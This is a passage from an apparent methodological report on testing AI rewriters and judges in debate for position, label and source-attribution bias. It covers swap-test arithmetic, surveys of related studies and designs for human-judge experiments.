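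After each run, the researchers subtract Y's score from X's, using any of the text scores, such as the share of each side's points that the rewrite keeps. If the effects simply add up, this gap has three parts: *d*, the difference between the two arguments; *p*, what an argument gains by coming first instead of second (the position effect); and *l*, what it gains from being labelled A instead of B.

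| Run | First argument | Second argument | Gap (X minus Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | X, as A | Y, as B | *d* + *p* + *l* |
| Labels exchanged | X, as B | Y, as A | *d* + *p* − *l* |
| Order exchanged | Y, as B | X, as A | *d* − *p* + *l* |
| Both exchanged | Y, as A | X, as B | *d* − *p* − *l* |

The average of the four gaps is *d*. Half the difference between the average gap with X first and the average gap with Y first is *p*, and the same calculation with the labels gives *l*. If the effects add up, as assumed, the first and last gaps in the table should have the same total as the middle two. If the totals differ, label and order interact.

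A common shortcut is to run only the first and last rows. For example, *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) always labelled the first answer shown to an AI judge "Assistant A". This halves the number of runs, but it measures only the sum of *p* and *l*, so a preference for first place looks the same as a preference for the letter A.

Researchers who swap the labels also have to swap any mention of them within the arguments. Otherwise, if Y's argument contains the sentence "Side A ignores the cost", Y will seem to attack itself once it is labelled Side A. Labels with a meaning, such as Pro and Con, are harder to swap, because the label "Con" above an argument for the motion contradicts the text. A team whose system uses Pro and Con can instead compare those labels with neutral ones.

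If the rewriter handles each argument in a separate run and isn't told who spoke first, the team needs only the label test. If the team also leaves out the labels, neither test applies.

### A worked example

Suppose the labels make no difference, and the researchers count the share of points that each argument keeps.

| Order in the rewriter's input | X keeps | Y keeps | Gap (X minus Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
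| X first | 84% | 74% | +10 |
| Y first | 78% | 80% | −2 |

Each argument keeps six points more when it comes first, so the position effect is 6:

$$p = \frac{10 - (-2)}{2} = 6 \qquad\qquad d = \frac{10 + (-2)}{2} = 4$$

The difference between the sides is 4 points. Running only the first order would have shown a ten-point advantage for X, most of it due to the order, while running only the second would have shown a small advantage for Y.

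Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for the verdicts of an AI judge. They use log-odds, the logarithm of one side's chance of winning divided by the other's, because percentages stop at 100, so the same influence moves a near-certain verdict by fewer points. Judging each pair of answers in both orders lets researchers calculate the judge's preference between the answers separately from its position bias, while a single order gives only the sum of the two. The proof assumes that the position bias is the same for every pair.

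That assumption can fail, so it is worth reporting how much each argument gains by coming first. If X kept 84% in first place and 74% in second, while Y kept 80% and 78%, X would gain ten points from going first and Y only two, though the average position effect would still be six points. This could happen if the rewriter compresses whatever comes second and X is the longer argument.

The remaining four-point difference could come from a rewriter that favours X's conclusion, or from other differences between the two arguments, which the swap left unchanged. X may make ten separate points while Y's points overlap, and a rewriter that merges overlapping points would lower Y's count more, whichever side Y was on. The software that counts the points may also recognise X's more easily.

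In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges that compare pairs of answers and may prefer elaborate ones. They proved that varying the order of the answers reveals a judge's preference for first or second place, but that no number of such comparisons can show how much of the remaining preference is due to the answers' quality and how much to their elaborate style. In 48 sets of real verdicts, every possible split between the two fitted the data equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. Presenting the same content in a terse version and an elaborate one did separate them, because the style changed while the quality stayed the same. For a rewriter, the equivalent is the test that pairs a clear and a clumsy version of one argument.

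### Speaking order, input order and screen order

The order of the two sides can matter when the debaters speak, when the rewriter reads their arguments and when the judge sees the rewritten texts. In a simple system, the side that opens the debate also comes first in the rewriter's input and on the judge's screen. If reversing all three orders at once changed the result, that would show that order matters, but not at which stage.

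The remedy depends on where the advantage arises. If it comes from the order in which the rewriter reads the two cases, the researchers can have each argument rewritten separately. If it comes from the order in which the judge sees them, they can randomise that order. If it arises in the debate itself, they need to change the debate's rules. To test the rewriter's reading order, the researchers keep the debate unchanged, reverse the order in which the rewriter reads the cases, and show the judge the rewritten texts in their original order. To test the display order, they keep one pair of rewritten texts and reverse only the order in which the judge sees them.

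Evidence about input order is mixed, and it comes from summarising. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) used 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, with one supportive, one neutral and one opposed article in each set. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a neutral overview of each set for each of the six possible article orders. The overviews were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, regardless of its stance, by 0.02 to 0.04 on a similarity score. Measures of shared wording and factual consistency showed no significant effect.

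*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found no consistent effect of position when GPT-5-mini and a Qwen model summarised 500 or 1,000 public comments. In the parliamentary summaries that Cunningham and colleagues studied, the favoured position depended on the model. All these tasks required fitting several texts into one summary. A rewriter that restates each argument at its own length has less need to shorten one to make room for the other, so its position effect may well be smaller, but this should be tested separately.

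### Early evidence from AI judges of debates

Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, separated several effects of order and labelling in debates. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to pick the winners of debates from the website debate.org, where audience votes had already decided the winners. Both models are long out of date, so the sizes of the effects are only of historical interest, but the design is still a good example for a swap test. The researchers chose 1,300 debates so that Pro opened half of them and Con opened the other half, and each side won equally often within each half.

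Both models favoured whichever side was named second in the question at the end of the prompt. The researchers labelled the sides A and B and compared a shuffled naming order with one that always named Con second. Switching from the shuffled order to the fixed one changed 54 of GPT-4's verdicts to Con and 6 to Pro.

The labels had larger effects. GPT-3.5 favoured the side labelled B over the side labelled A and, much more strongly, −1 over 1. Swapping the labels 1 and −1 changed 589 verdicts, 556 of them in favour of the side newly labelled −1. The letters M and N, which people seldom use to rank things, had little effect.

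Exchanging "Pro" and "Con" changed 587 of GPT-4's verdicts, all but 6 of them in favour of the side now called "Con". Liu, Liu and He point out that the swapped labels contradicted what the debaters were saying, which may have confused the model. But confusion alone should have changed verdicts in both directions, so the word "Con" itself probably had some effect.

Speaking last also helped. With the labels A and B, GPT-3.5 picked Pro in 61% of the debates that Pro ended and 33% of those that Con ended. For GPT-4 the figures were 55% and 45%. The audience had split evenly in both groups, so it hadn't judged the last speakers to be better debaters.

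### Position effects in current models

Answer order affects the verdicts of the best current AI judges much less than those of older ones. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave AI judges 439 pairs of answers in both orders. To exclude random changes, they took the share of verdicts that changed when the order was swapped and subtracted the share that changed when they sent an identical prompt again. For five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the difference was at most 6 verdicts in 100. For two models from 2024, it was 21 and 37.

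Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which cost far less to run and return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. All eight had a position bias, even though the prompt told them to ignore the order. For one model, the bias reached 24 verdicts in 100. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a similar spread among 21 judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the first and second positions almost equally often, while Qwen 3 8B was 19 percentage points away from an even split.

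A model's position effect can change direction from one task to another, so a team can't measure it once and subtract it everywhere. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality, showing it each pair in both orders. When its two verdicts on a pair disagreed, it had chosen the text shown first both times in 97% of cases for the school texts and 3% for the essays.

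These experiments used pairs of separate texts. In two-sided debates about Covid and climate claims, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that GPT-4o's accuracy depended on whether the correct debater spoke first, and that speaking order had less effect on a much smaller Qwen model. None of these models rewrote the texts. A model that no longer prefers the first answer when it picks a winner might still restate that answer more fully than the second.

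### When the swapped runs disagree

If the judge picks X when the rewriter read X first, and Y when the rewriter read Y first, researchers can average the two results, call the debate a tie, or report how often such disagreements occur.

If the judge only names a winner and its verdicts in the two runs conflict, averaging them is the same as calling a tie, since each side gets half a win. The two methods differ if the judge gives probabilities. If it gives X a 90% chance of winning in one run and 40% in the other, the average is 65%, but the tie rule ignores how much more confident the judge was in the first verdict.

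*Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) used the tie rule to compare documents, then ignored ties when counting each document's wins. That may be fine for ranking documents, but it would be a mistake in a test for tilt. A small tilt changes verdicts mainly in close debates, which are also the most likely to end in a tie. Brocai and Becker found that GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap for 96% of the pairs of school texts that teachers had rated furthest apart, but for only 66% of the closest pairs. Counting each tie as half a win for each side keeps close debates in the data.

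A tie also doesn't prove that two texts are equally good. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, used 100 pairs of answers in which one answer usually had the more complete reasoning. Two human annotators both preferred that answer in 91 pairs. As the instructions to ignore citations became stricter, AI judges began to call ties on such pairs. Those ties came from the instructions, not from swapping.

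The disagreement rate, which is how often the winner changes after a swap, is worth reporting with its direction alongside the average. Suppose 20 debates in 100 change winner. If whichever side speaks first wins both runs in 19 of them, the cause is almost certainly position. If the first speaker wins both runs in 10 and the second speaker does in the other 10, there is no overall position effect, and repeated runs with identical input can show whether the changes are random variation.

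Averaging removes the position effect from the mean, because each argument appears in each place in half the runs, but the effect remains in individual debates. In the worked example, the average gap is four points in favour of X, but each judge reads a rewrite that favours either X by ten points or Y by two. Randomising the order gives both sides an equal chance of the better place, but one side still has that advantage in each debate.

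An AI judge can read both versions of every debate. For typed decision models, Lukassen and colleagues found that averaging the two orders doubled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. A human judge who has read one version can't judge the other independently, so a team would need a second judge for every debate.

### Debates that cannot be reordered

The swap test works best on arguments that stand alone, but debaters reply to each other. In the holiday debate, the Bali debater answers the Alaska debater's objection by saying that an expedited passport takes two weeks. If the rewriter reads the Bali case first, this answer comes before the objection, and the rewriter may drop it as irrelevant. This would look like a position effect, even though the rewriter dropped the answer because the swap had broken up the exchange.

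Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when they compared two debate formats in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. In sequential debate, the second speaker sees the first speaker's argument before replying in the same round. In simultaneous debate, both write at once and see only the arguments from earlier rounds. Four models debated 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

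For the simultaneous debates, the researchers swapped the two arguments within each round and averaged the verdicts. They couldn't do this with the sequential debates, because replies would have come before the arguments they answered. Instead, they ran each debate again with the other model speaking first, and called this a pseudo-swap. This balances the models' chances of speaking second, but it produces a new debate with new arguments, so it can't show how a judge or a rewriter would treat the same text in a different place.

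Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, so the second speaker would have won about 145 if order made no difference. It won significantly more than that in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The second speaker gets one more chance to attack and the last word, so the advantage could come from better arguments as well as from the judge's response to speaking order.

The design leaves room for another explanation. The opening speaker chose its position after reading a description of a judge whose views clashed with the model's own, and it often switched sides to match that judge. This often left the second speaker with the position that the models themselves found more convincing, and the actual judge never played the character described.

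Speaking first can also be an advantage. In *When Order Matters* (2026), groups of one strong and two weaker models discussed a question and took the majority's answer. The strong model had 21 percentage points more influence when it spoke first than when it spoke last. Those models could change their answers, but debaters with assigned sides can't, so the first speaker in a debate can't win over its opponent. In the detective debates of Liu and colleagues, human judges also leaned towards the first speaker.

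Swapping the speaking order is easier when turns are simultaneous, because researchers can exchange the two arguments within a round without putting a reply before the argument it answers. Carro and colleagues did this in their 2026 study. They chose simultaneous turns because sequential debate can bias a judge towards the second speaker. The rounds still have to stay in sequence.

### Preferences for a conclusion

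Swapping labels and speaking order can't detect a rewriter that favours a conclusion. Suppose a rewriter always restates arguments for nuclear power more fully, by four points, whatever their label or position. Neither swap changes this advantage, so *d* includes the four points along with every difference that comes from the texts themselves rather than from bias. Averaging over 500 debates about nuclear power doesn't separate the two, because the arguments in favour may differ from those against as a group, for instance by relying more on figures.

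Liu, Liu and He found the same limit. After they shuffled both the labels and the order in which the question named the sides, GPT-3.5 still leaned towards Pro and GPT-4 towards Con. Both models were given the same kind of balanced material but leaned in opposite directions, so at least one of the leans probably came from the model rather than from the audience misjudging the debates.

The same reasoning applies to rewriters. If one rewriter gives a *d* of +4 and another gives −3 on the same arguments with the same scoring, the arguments alone can't explain both results. The comparison doesn't show which rewriter is biased, and it would miss a preference that both share, which is quite possible for models with similar training data. Researchers also can't copy Xu and colleagues' solution, because reversing the conclusion changes the content too.

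## Attributing the same argument to different sides

An AI may restate an argument less favourably because of who supposedly made it. To test for this, researchers give the AI the same text several times and change only the attribution. Cunningham and colleagues could not do this with the parliamentary speeches they studied.

The transcript of an AI debate may attribute each side's arguments by naming the model that wrote them, the company that made the model, or the position the debater had to defend.

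### Running the test

Suppose an argument says that a city should raise its minimum wage because employment grew by 2% in towns that did so. The researchers make three copies. They add a line above the first crediting the argument to a trade union and a line above the second crediting it to an employers' association. The third copy names nobody. The AI rewrites each copy many times, always in a fresh session. The researchers then shuffle the outputs and give them to people or software to score, without revealing which copy each came from.

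Let *R*(*x*; *u*) be the rewrite of text *x* when the prompt credits it to source *u*, and let *s* be the score. The effect of crediting *u* instead of *v* is

$$\overline{s(R(x;u))} - \overline{s(R(x;v))}$$

The raw score doesn't appear, because both rewrites start from the same raw text.

Blind scoring fails if the rewrite reveals the source. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had language models summarise job applications under different names and told the models to refer to every applicant neutrally. Almost all the summaries (99.6%) left out the first name, and none contained a surname or a gendered pronoun. A rewriter could be given the same instruction.

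The wording of an attribution can change more than who is speaking. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models defer more to an expert source or to a user who claims expertise. In one version, the expert source stated the answer flatly, while the user was only "pretty sure" of it, so the claims differed in confidence as well as speaker. A second version identified the speaker first and then used exactly the same sentence in both cases, which is the better design for a rewriting test.

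Adding any name may also affect the ratings. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) found that AI judges rated the same content 0.07 to 0.15 points lower when it appeared to come from named people. The comparison also changed the apparent number of speakers, so the names may not fully explain the difference. A fourth copy credited to "a debater" would help separate the effect of having a source from the effect of a particular one.

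### Agreement with and without a source

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether AI models rate the same statement differently when it is credited to different sources. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, including lockdowns, healthcare and the war in Ukraine. The same models then rated how much they agreed with each of the 4,800 statements under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source. The others credited the statement to a person, to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name.

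When the statements had no named source, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater. Crediting them to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, dropped the most, by about 6 percentage points across all topics. On international relations, its agreement fell by 24 points and Grok 2's by 14. Mistral and o3-mini fell by under 5 points, and Mistral's drop was not statistically significant.

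The effect depended on what the statement said. DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. The model seems to have reacted to a mismatch between the speaker and the claim. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people than with unattributed ones, so the results don't fit a general bias against Chinese sources well.

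In AI debate, the attribution a rewriter is most likely to see is a model's name. Three of the four models agreed less with statements when told that they had written them, even when another model had. The fourth, o3-mini, agreed slightly more. A team therefore can't assume that a rewriter will favour a side that it takes to be a copy of itself.

### Ratings taken within one conversation

Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, first explored mismatch in 26 runs with Petri, Anthropic's tool for having one model question another. In a typical run, the questioning model presented a short policy argument and asked for a rating of its strength from 0 to 1. It then presented the same argument six more times in the same conversation, crediting it to researchers, politicians and think tanks. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the ratings in 15 runs and GPT-4o in 11.

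Some ratings fell when the source was surprising. An argument for keeping Germany's debt brake, a constitutional limit on government borrowing, went from 0.65 to 0.60 when credited to a leader of the centre-left SPD, and Claude explained that the position didn't fit the party's usual stance. But an argument for reforming the debt brake rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when credited to Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, because his apparent change of mind suggested that the economic case must be strong. In eight runs, the ratings didn't change.

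These seven ratings are weak evidence about attribution because they are not independent. The model could see its earlier answers, so it might repeat a rating to stay consistent, or change it because being asked seven times about the same text suggests that the source is supposed to matter. The order of the sources could also affect the ratings.

In three runs in the public logs, Claude rated the argument that AI regulation mainly benefits large companies, both without a source and credited to the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, a foundation close to the trade unions. Two of the runs kept Claude's earlier answers in view, and the rating dropped from 0.65 without a source to 0.50 in one and 0.45 in the other when the argument was credited to the foundation. In the third run, the questioning model deleted each earlier answer before asking again, and the rating was 0.72 both with and without the foundation's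 name. Much of the apparent bias in the first two runs may therefore have come from Claude seeing its earlier answers. The third run can't settle this alone, especially as each of its later requests also contained the unattributed text.

### Crossing arguments with sources

Loi then ran a preregistered study, *The Argument and the Letterhead* (2026), whose design was public before data collection began. It used six fixed texts, an opposing pair on each of three topics: AI policy in the United States, the debt brake, and nuclear energy in Switzerland. Five chat models and one specialised evaluator gave 2,976 usable ratings, each in a separate request. The clearest result came from GPT-6 Sol, which rated two arguments about AI policy under the names of CODEPINK, an anti-war organisation, and College Republicans, a conservative student group.

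| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.280 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

The interaction is the difference between the two differences:

$$(0.359 - 0.639) - (0.742 - 0.721) = -0.280 - 0.021 = -0.301$$

A constant preference for one source wouldn't create an interaction. Suppose two arguments were rated 0.50 and 0.70 when attributed to CODEPINK, and 0.60 and 0.80 when attributed to College Republicans. The CODEPINK rating minus the College Republicans rating would be −0.10 for both arguments, so the interaction would be zero. A difference in quality between the arguments wouldn't create an interaction either, because the better argument would score higher under both names.

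Ratings stop at 1, so a constant preference could produce smaller differences near the top of the scale. Converting the ratings to log-odds shows that this can't explain the result. On the national-security argument, College Republicans have an advantage of 1.15 in log-odds over CODEPINK. With the same advantage on the civil-rights argument, where CODEPINK's rating was 0.742, College Republicans would have been rated 0.90, but they were rated 0.721.

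Averaging over the two arguments would have hidden these results. The average difference between the sources is −0.13, which suggests a moderate preference for College Republicans, but the difference is more than twice that size on one argument and has the opposite sign on the other.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol each also showed interactions larger than 0.05 on at least one German and one Swiss comparison. GPT-4o and the specialised evaluator stayed below that level on every pair tested. The many ratings cover only six texts, so the study is better evidence of how these models treat those texts than of how often such effects occur.

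A mismatch between source and argument could plausibly explain the main results, but the sources also differ in fame, expertise and credibility. One comparison used two groups from the same side of the debt-brake debate, the far-right AfD and the liberal Junge Liberale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still treated them differently depending on the argument, so penalising sources for departing from their side can't be the full explanation.

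The preregistered study had no unattributed condition, so we know that the national-security argument was rated lower under CODEPINK's name than under College Republicans', but not which name changed the rating. If the argument would have scored 0.64 without a source, CODEPINK's name lowered its score by 0.28, but if it would have scored 0.36, College Republicans' name raised it by 0.28. Both names may also have affected the score. A team needs an unattributed copy to find out whether naming the debaters harms one of them. It also needs one to test Lindner's case, where an unexpected source seemed to make an argument more convincing, because without that baseline the team can't tell whether the source raised the rating or just lowered it less than the other source did.

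### From ratings to rewritten text

Germani and Spitale's experiment and both of Loi's studies measured ratings, not rewriting. Ratings alone can't show whether a model that gives one source's argument a lower score would restate it accurately or turn "employment grew" into "the union claims that employment grew".

The closest evidence on model-written text comes from a study of job applications. Nghiem and colleagues built 1,073 artificial CVs, paired them with real job advertisements and gave each applicant eight different names, associated with four ethnic groups and two genders. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries. Each summary had three sentences of facts from the CV and one sentence evaluating the applicant's fit for the job.

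Wording could differ between names by chance, so Nghiem and colleagues also ran every version twice with the name unchanged. Summaries of the same CV had slightly fewer words in common when the names differed than when they matched. The facts stayed largely stable, but the evaluative sentence changed more, mainly in a minority of cases and mainly with the three open models. In one example, Llama wrote about a chief executive's "ability to direct staff" under one name and simply listed staff management among the strengths under another.

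These changes affected later decisions. GPT-4o-mini scored the applicants' fit on a ten-point scale. The scores under the eight names differed by two points or more for 5.4% of applications when it read the CVs directly, 5.9% when it read Gemma's full summaries, and 14.0% when it read only the evaluative sentences Gemma had written. The direct scores consistently favoured some groups, while the scores based on the evaluative sentences showed no significant difference between groups. An audit that compared only group averages would therefore have approved the evaluative sentences, even though they led to the least consistent scores for individual applicants.

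Much of that inconsistency had little to do with names. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name made an unusually large difference to the evaluative sentence, rerunning the model with the same name also made an unusually large difference. Anyone testing a rewriter should therefore compare how often large changes occur when the attribution changes with how often they occur when the same prompt is repeated. The results also give a reason to ban evaluative remarks such as "this side makes a compelling case" from the standard form. The models in the study are old and mostly small, though, so a current rewriter may well be more consistent.

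Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, studied a task closer to rewriting political arguments. They took official explanations of party positions from the 2025 German and Dutch elections, used a language model to put them into a standard form, and replaced each party's name with a placeholder so that they could insert any name. They then had Qwen3.6 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each explain a party's position to a user based on such a passage.

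In one condition, the passage under a party's name gave the position of its most distant opponent. On the German data, overall scores stayed within one percentage point of the usual 97%, so the models mostly reported what the passage said, even when it contradicted the party's known views. But they softened the language more often. The share of answers that avoided softening fell by about 13 points on average (17 for GPT-5.4 and 9 for Claude). A judge might well find a softened argument less convincing.

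The mismatch may not explain all of the softening. A party at the edge of the political spectrum is the most distant opponent of several others, so its passages could appear more often in the swapped condition, and they might already contain sharper language. Replacing the real names with labels such as "Party A" avoids this problem because the passages stay the same. Peters and colleagues also made that comparison and report that the models' failures shift with party labels. None of the models were told to rely only on the passage, as a rewriter normally would be.

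In an older experiment, *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, Zhou and Tan (2023) swapped the names Donald Trump and Joe Biden in news articles. Three summarisers that wrote their own sentences named Trump less often than Biden. The politicians were the subjects of the articles rather than their authors, and the swap often made an article false, for instance by crediting one president's decisions to the other. Swapping names within a debater's argument could also make it false.

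Results can also depend on how explicitly the prompt describes the author. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on 600 school essays and changed only the description of the student. When the prompt said that a student was Black, was learning English or had a learning disability, the models often praised the same essay more and criticised it less substantively. Names that only suggested a student's background had smaller and less consistent effects.

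Even a thorough attribution test can miss a reaction to the author, because the wording of an argument also gives clues about who wrote it. *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that phrasing associated with men or women influenced models more than explicit markers such as names. Because the text stays the same, a rewriter that treats an argument worse for sounding like a trade unionist wrote it will do so in every copy, and changing the name may make no difference.

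### Arguments that fit only one side

Few arguments suit both sides of a debate. If researchers attribute an argument for a higher minimum wage to the side that opposes it, the rewriter may treat the attribution as a mistake or comment on the contradiction. Researchers can avoid this in three main ways.

| Remedy | What changes between runs | Can it reveal a preference for a conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
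| Factual statements that both sides could use | Which side cites the fact | No, the fact supports neither conclusion |
| Arguments about an invented policy | Which group makes the argument | No, except where the policy resembles a real one |
| Mirrored argument pairs | The conclusion and the source, separately | Yes, if the two arguments match closely |

Both sides of a debate over raising the minimum wage might cite the fact that one worker in nine in the city earns it. A supporter could use this fact to show how many people would gain, and an opponent to show how much employers would have to pay. A rewriter that states the fact plainly for one side but writes "opponents claim" for the other treats the sides differently. Simple facts leave little room for interpretation, so this is a clean test of attribution but an easy one to pass.

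Researchers can attribute a complete argument to either side if the policy is invented. For example, they could describe a fictional city that plans to move waste collection from the city council to its districts, and credit the same case for the plan to a trade union in one version and an employers' association in the other. Both attributions are believable because neither group has a known position on the plan. The test can show whether the rewriter prefers unions to employers, but it reveals little about how the rewriter treats arguments on real controversies, because its training data contained many opinions about those.

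Only mirrored argument pairs vary the conclusion itself. One argument might say that employment rose by 2% in twelve towns after they increased the minimum wage, so the city should do the same. The other would say that employment fell by 2%, so the city should not. Length, structure, certainty and type of evidence are the same. The researchers credit each argument to the union, to the employers and to nobody, which makes six versions. Suppose the rewriter keeps these shares of each argument's points in the four attributed versions:

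| Argument | Credited to the union | Credited to the employers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the increase | 86% | 82% | 84% |
| Against the increase | 76% | 80% | 78% |
| Average | 81% | 81% | |

The two sources have the same average, so the rewriter has no general preference for either. It keeps six points more of the argument for the increase, which suggests it prefers that conclusion. The interaction is (86 − 82) − (76 − 80) = 8 points, because the rewriter keeps more of each argument when it is attributed to the source people would expect to make it.

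In an ordinary debate between the two, the union would argue for the increase and the employers against it, so each case would come from the expected source. The rewriter would keep 86% of one case and 80% of the other. This six-point gap is the same as in the averages because the bonus for a good fit helps both sides equally. A large interaction therefore doesn't always mean a large bias in real debates. It matters more when an assigned position clashes with the debater's identity, for example if a transcript shows that a model made by a large AI company has to argue for breaking up large AI companies.

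Loi's texts took opposite positions, but comparing their scores can't show whether a model favours one side. Averaged over the two sources, GPT-6 Sol gave the civil-rights argument 0.73 and the national-security argument 0.50. The model could prefer the first conclusion, or the first argument could be better. Loi's design doesn't need to separate these explanations, because a difference in quality cancels out of the interaction between argument and source. Studying the difference between the arguments themselves requires mirrored pairs.

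Mirrored pairs have a weakness, because changing one number can change how believable an argument is. Most models have been trained on text saying that lower speed limits reduce injuries. If the mirrored version of an argument has injuries rising, the rewriter might hedge the claim because it conflicts with that text, whether or not it favours a side on speed limits. The minimum wage is a safer topic because studies have found effects in both directions. Using many pairs on different topics reduces the influence of any one bad match, but not of a flaw that favours the same side in every pair.

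### Whether a source should count

The attribution test treats any reaction to the source as a fault. Loi argues that this is sometimes wrong. A mathematical proof is valid whoever wrote it, but readers can't check most claims for themselves, so the source is part of the evidence. For example, a conservative institute that argues for a carbon tax may lose supporters by doing so, which gives readers some reason to think that the institute found the case convincing.

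The argument has little force when the experimenters assign the sides. A debater that defends the carbon tax because of a coin toss gives up nothing and would have defended the opposite answer had the toss gone the other way, so its name is no evidence of which answer is true. If both debaters are copies of one model, they are also equally reliable. The case is less clear when debaters choose their own answers, as in the original version of debate, because a reliable model's choice may be some evidence for that answer.

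Even then, the judge should weigh that evidence, not the rewriter. If the rewriter weakens an argument because of its source, and the judge sees the source's name and discounts the argument again, the same doubt counts twice. Loi raises a related concern about the ratings. In the models' explanations, doubts about whether a source would really say something became part of the score for the argument's strength. Loi wants models to judge separately whether the source would say it and how strong the argument is.

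The simplest way to stop a rewriter from treating a debater's argument differently because of who made it is to replace the debaters' identities with placeholders, like those of Peters and colleagues, and restore them afterwards if the judge needs them. The rewriter should keep any sources a debater cites, because they are part of the argument. If an argument credits its employment figures to the national statistics office, for example, dropping that credit removes a reason to believe the figures.

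## Human verdicts on raw and rewritten arguments

Researchers have to collect verdicts to find out whether a rewriter changes who wins. They show the raw version of a debate to some judges and the rewritten version to others, then compare how often each side wins. This measures tilt directly, including tilt from lost details that text scores would miss. It takes far longer than scoring texts, because a person has to read for several minutes to reach each verdict.

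### The basic experiment

Each judge reads either the raw or the rewritten version, chosen at random. This makes the two groups alike in politics, knowledge and patience, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. If a team instead collected verdicts on the raw debates in spring and on the rewritten ones in autumn, with an election in between, a change in the judges' opinions could look like tilt.

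Within each debate, the team should randomly assign about half the judges to read the raw arguments and the rest to read the rewritten ones. It then subtracts side A's win rate with the raw arguments from its win rate with the rewritten ones, and averages the differences across debates. Both groups see the same side labels, order of sides and instructions. If judges in real use will know they are reading a restatement, the team can tell both groups that an AI system may have edited the text.

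Rules for discarding careless judges can undo the randomisation. In their detective debates, Liu and colleagues dropped 29 of 400 judges for reading faster than 400 words a minute. In a test of a rewriter, the same rule could remove more people from the group reading rewritten arguments, because plain, standardised text is probably quicker to read. It is safer to check reading speed in a practice debate that everyone reads before random assignment.

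### Rewriting only one side

Comparing raw and rewritten debates measures the tilt but doesn't show whether the rewriter improved A's argument or damaged B's. Two more groups of judges help distinguish these cases, one reading A's rewritten argument against B's raw one and the other reading A's raw argument against B's rewritten one. The table gives invented results for two rewriters.

| What the judges read | A's wins, first rewriter | A's wins, second rewriter |
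|---|---|---|
| Both arguments raw | 50% | 50% |
| Only A's rewritten | 60% | 47% |
| Only B's rewritten | 44% | 57% |
| Both rewritten | 54% | 54% |

Both rewriters tilt the debate towards A by four points. The first strengthens whichever argument it rewrites. A gains 10 points when only A's argument is rewritten, and B gains 6 when only B's is. The second weakens the arguments it rewrites, so A loses 3 points and B loses 7. A team that ran only the top and bottom rows would see the same result for both rewriters, even though the two need different repairs. With the second, the team should look for what B's arguments lost in the rewriting. The first may not have removed anything. B's arguments may have been better written to begin with and had less to gain, which separate controls would need to test.

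For the first rewriter, the tilt breaks down as

$$54 - 50 = (60 - 50) + (44 - 50) + (54 - 60 - 44 + 50)$$

or 4 = 10 − 6 + 0. The last bracket is the interaction between the two rewrites. It is zero in both columns of the table, but it won't always be. Suppose the rewriter drops a weak claim from A's argument. B's raw rebuttal quotes the claim, so a judge who reads A rewritten and B raw can still hold it against A. If the rewriter also cuts the quotation from B's rebuttal, the weak claim disappears from the debate, and A gains something that neither mixed group would reveal.

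The mixed groups need the same rewritten texts as the group that reads both rewrites. If the rewriter normally reads the two arguments together, the team should pair each of its two outputs with the opponent's raw text, because running the rewriter again on one argument alone would produce a different restatement.

A mixed debate also puts a tidy text next to an untidy one, which never happens in use, and judges may favour the tidy one for its looks. If that added 5 points in each mixed group, the first rewriter's real improvements would be 5 points for A and 1 for B, instead of 10 and 6, but the difference would still be 4. So the mixed groups are a more reliable guide to which side the rewriter helps more than to how much it helps either side.

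### One version per judge

If every judge read both versions, the second verdict would depend on the first, although this design would remove the differences between people. In the holiday debate, a judge who has read the raw version knows that an expedited passport takes two weeks. When the rewritten version leaves this out, the judge can fill it in from memory, and the test misses the omission. The judge may also repeat the first verdict to be consistent, which was also a problem with Loi's repeated ratings.

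When a judge reads both the raw and rewritten versions of an argument, memory and the wish to be consistent make the two verdicts more alike, so the measured tilt toward one side will usually be too small. Having half the judges read the rewritten version first doesn't solve this, because the effect occurs in either order. Using only each judge's first verdict avoids the problem but wastes the second reading.

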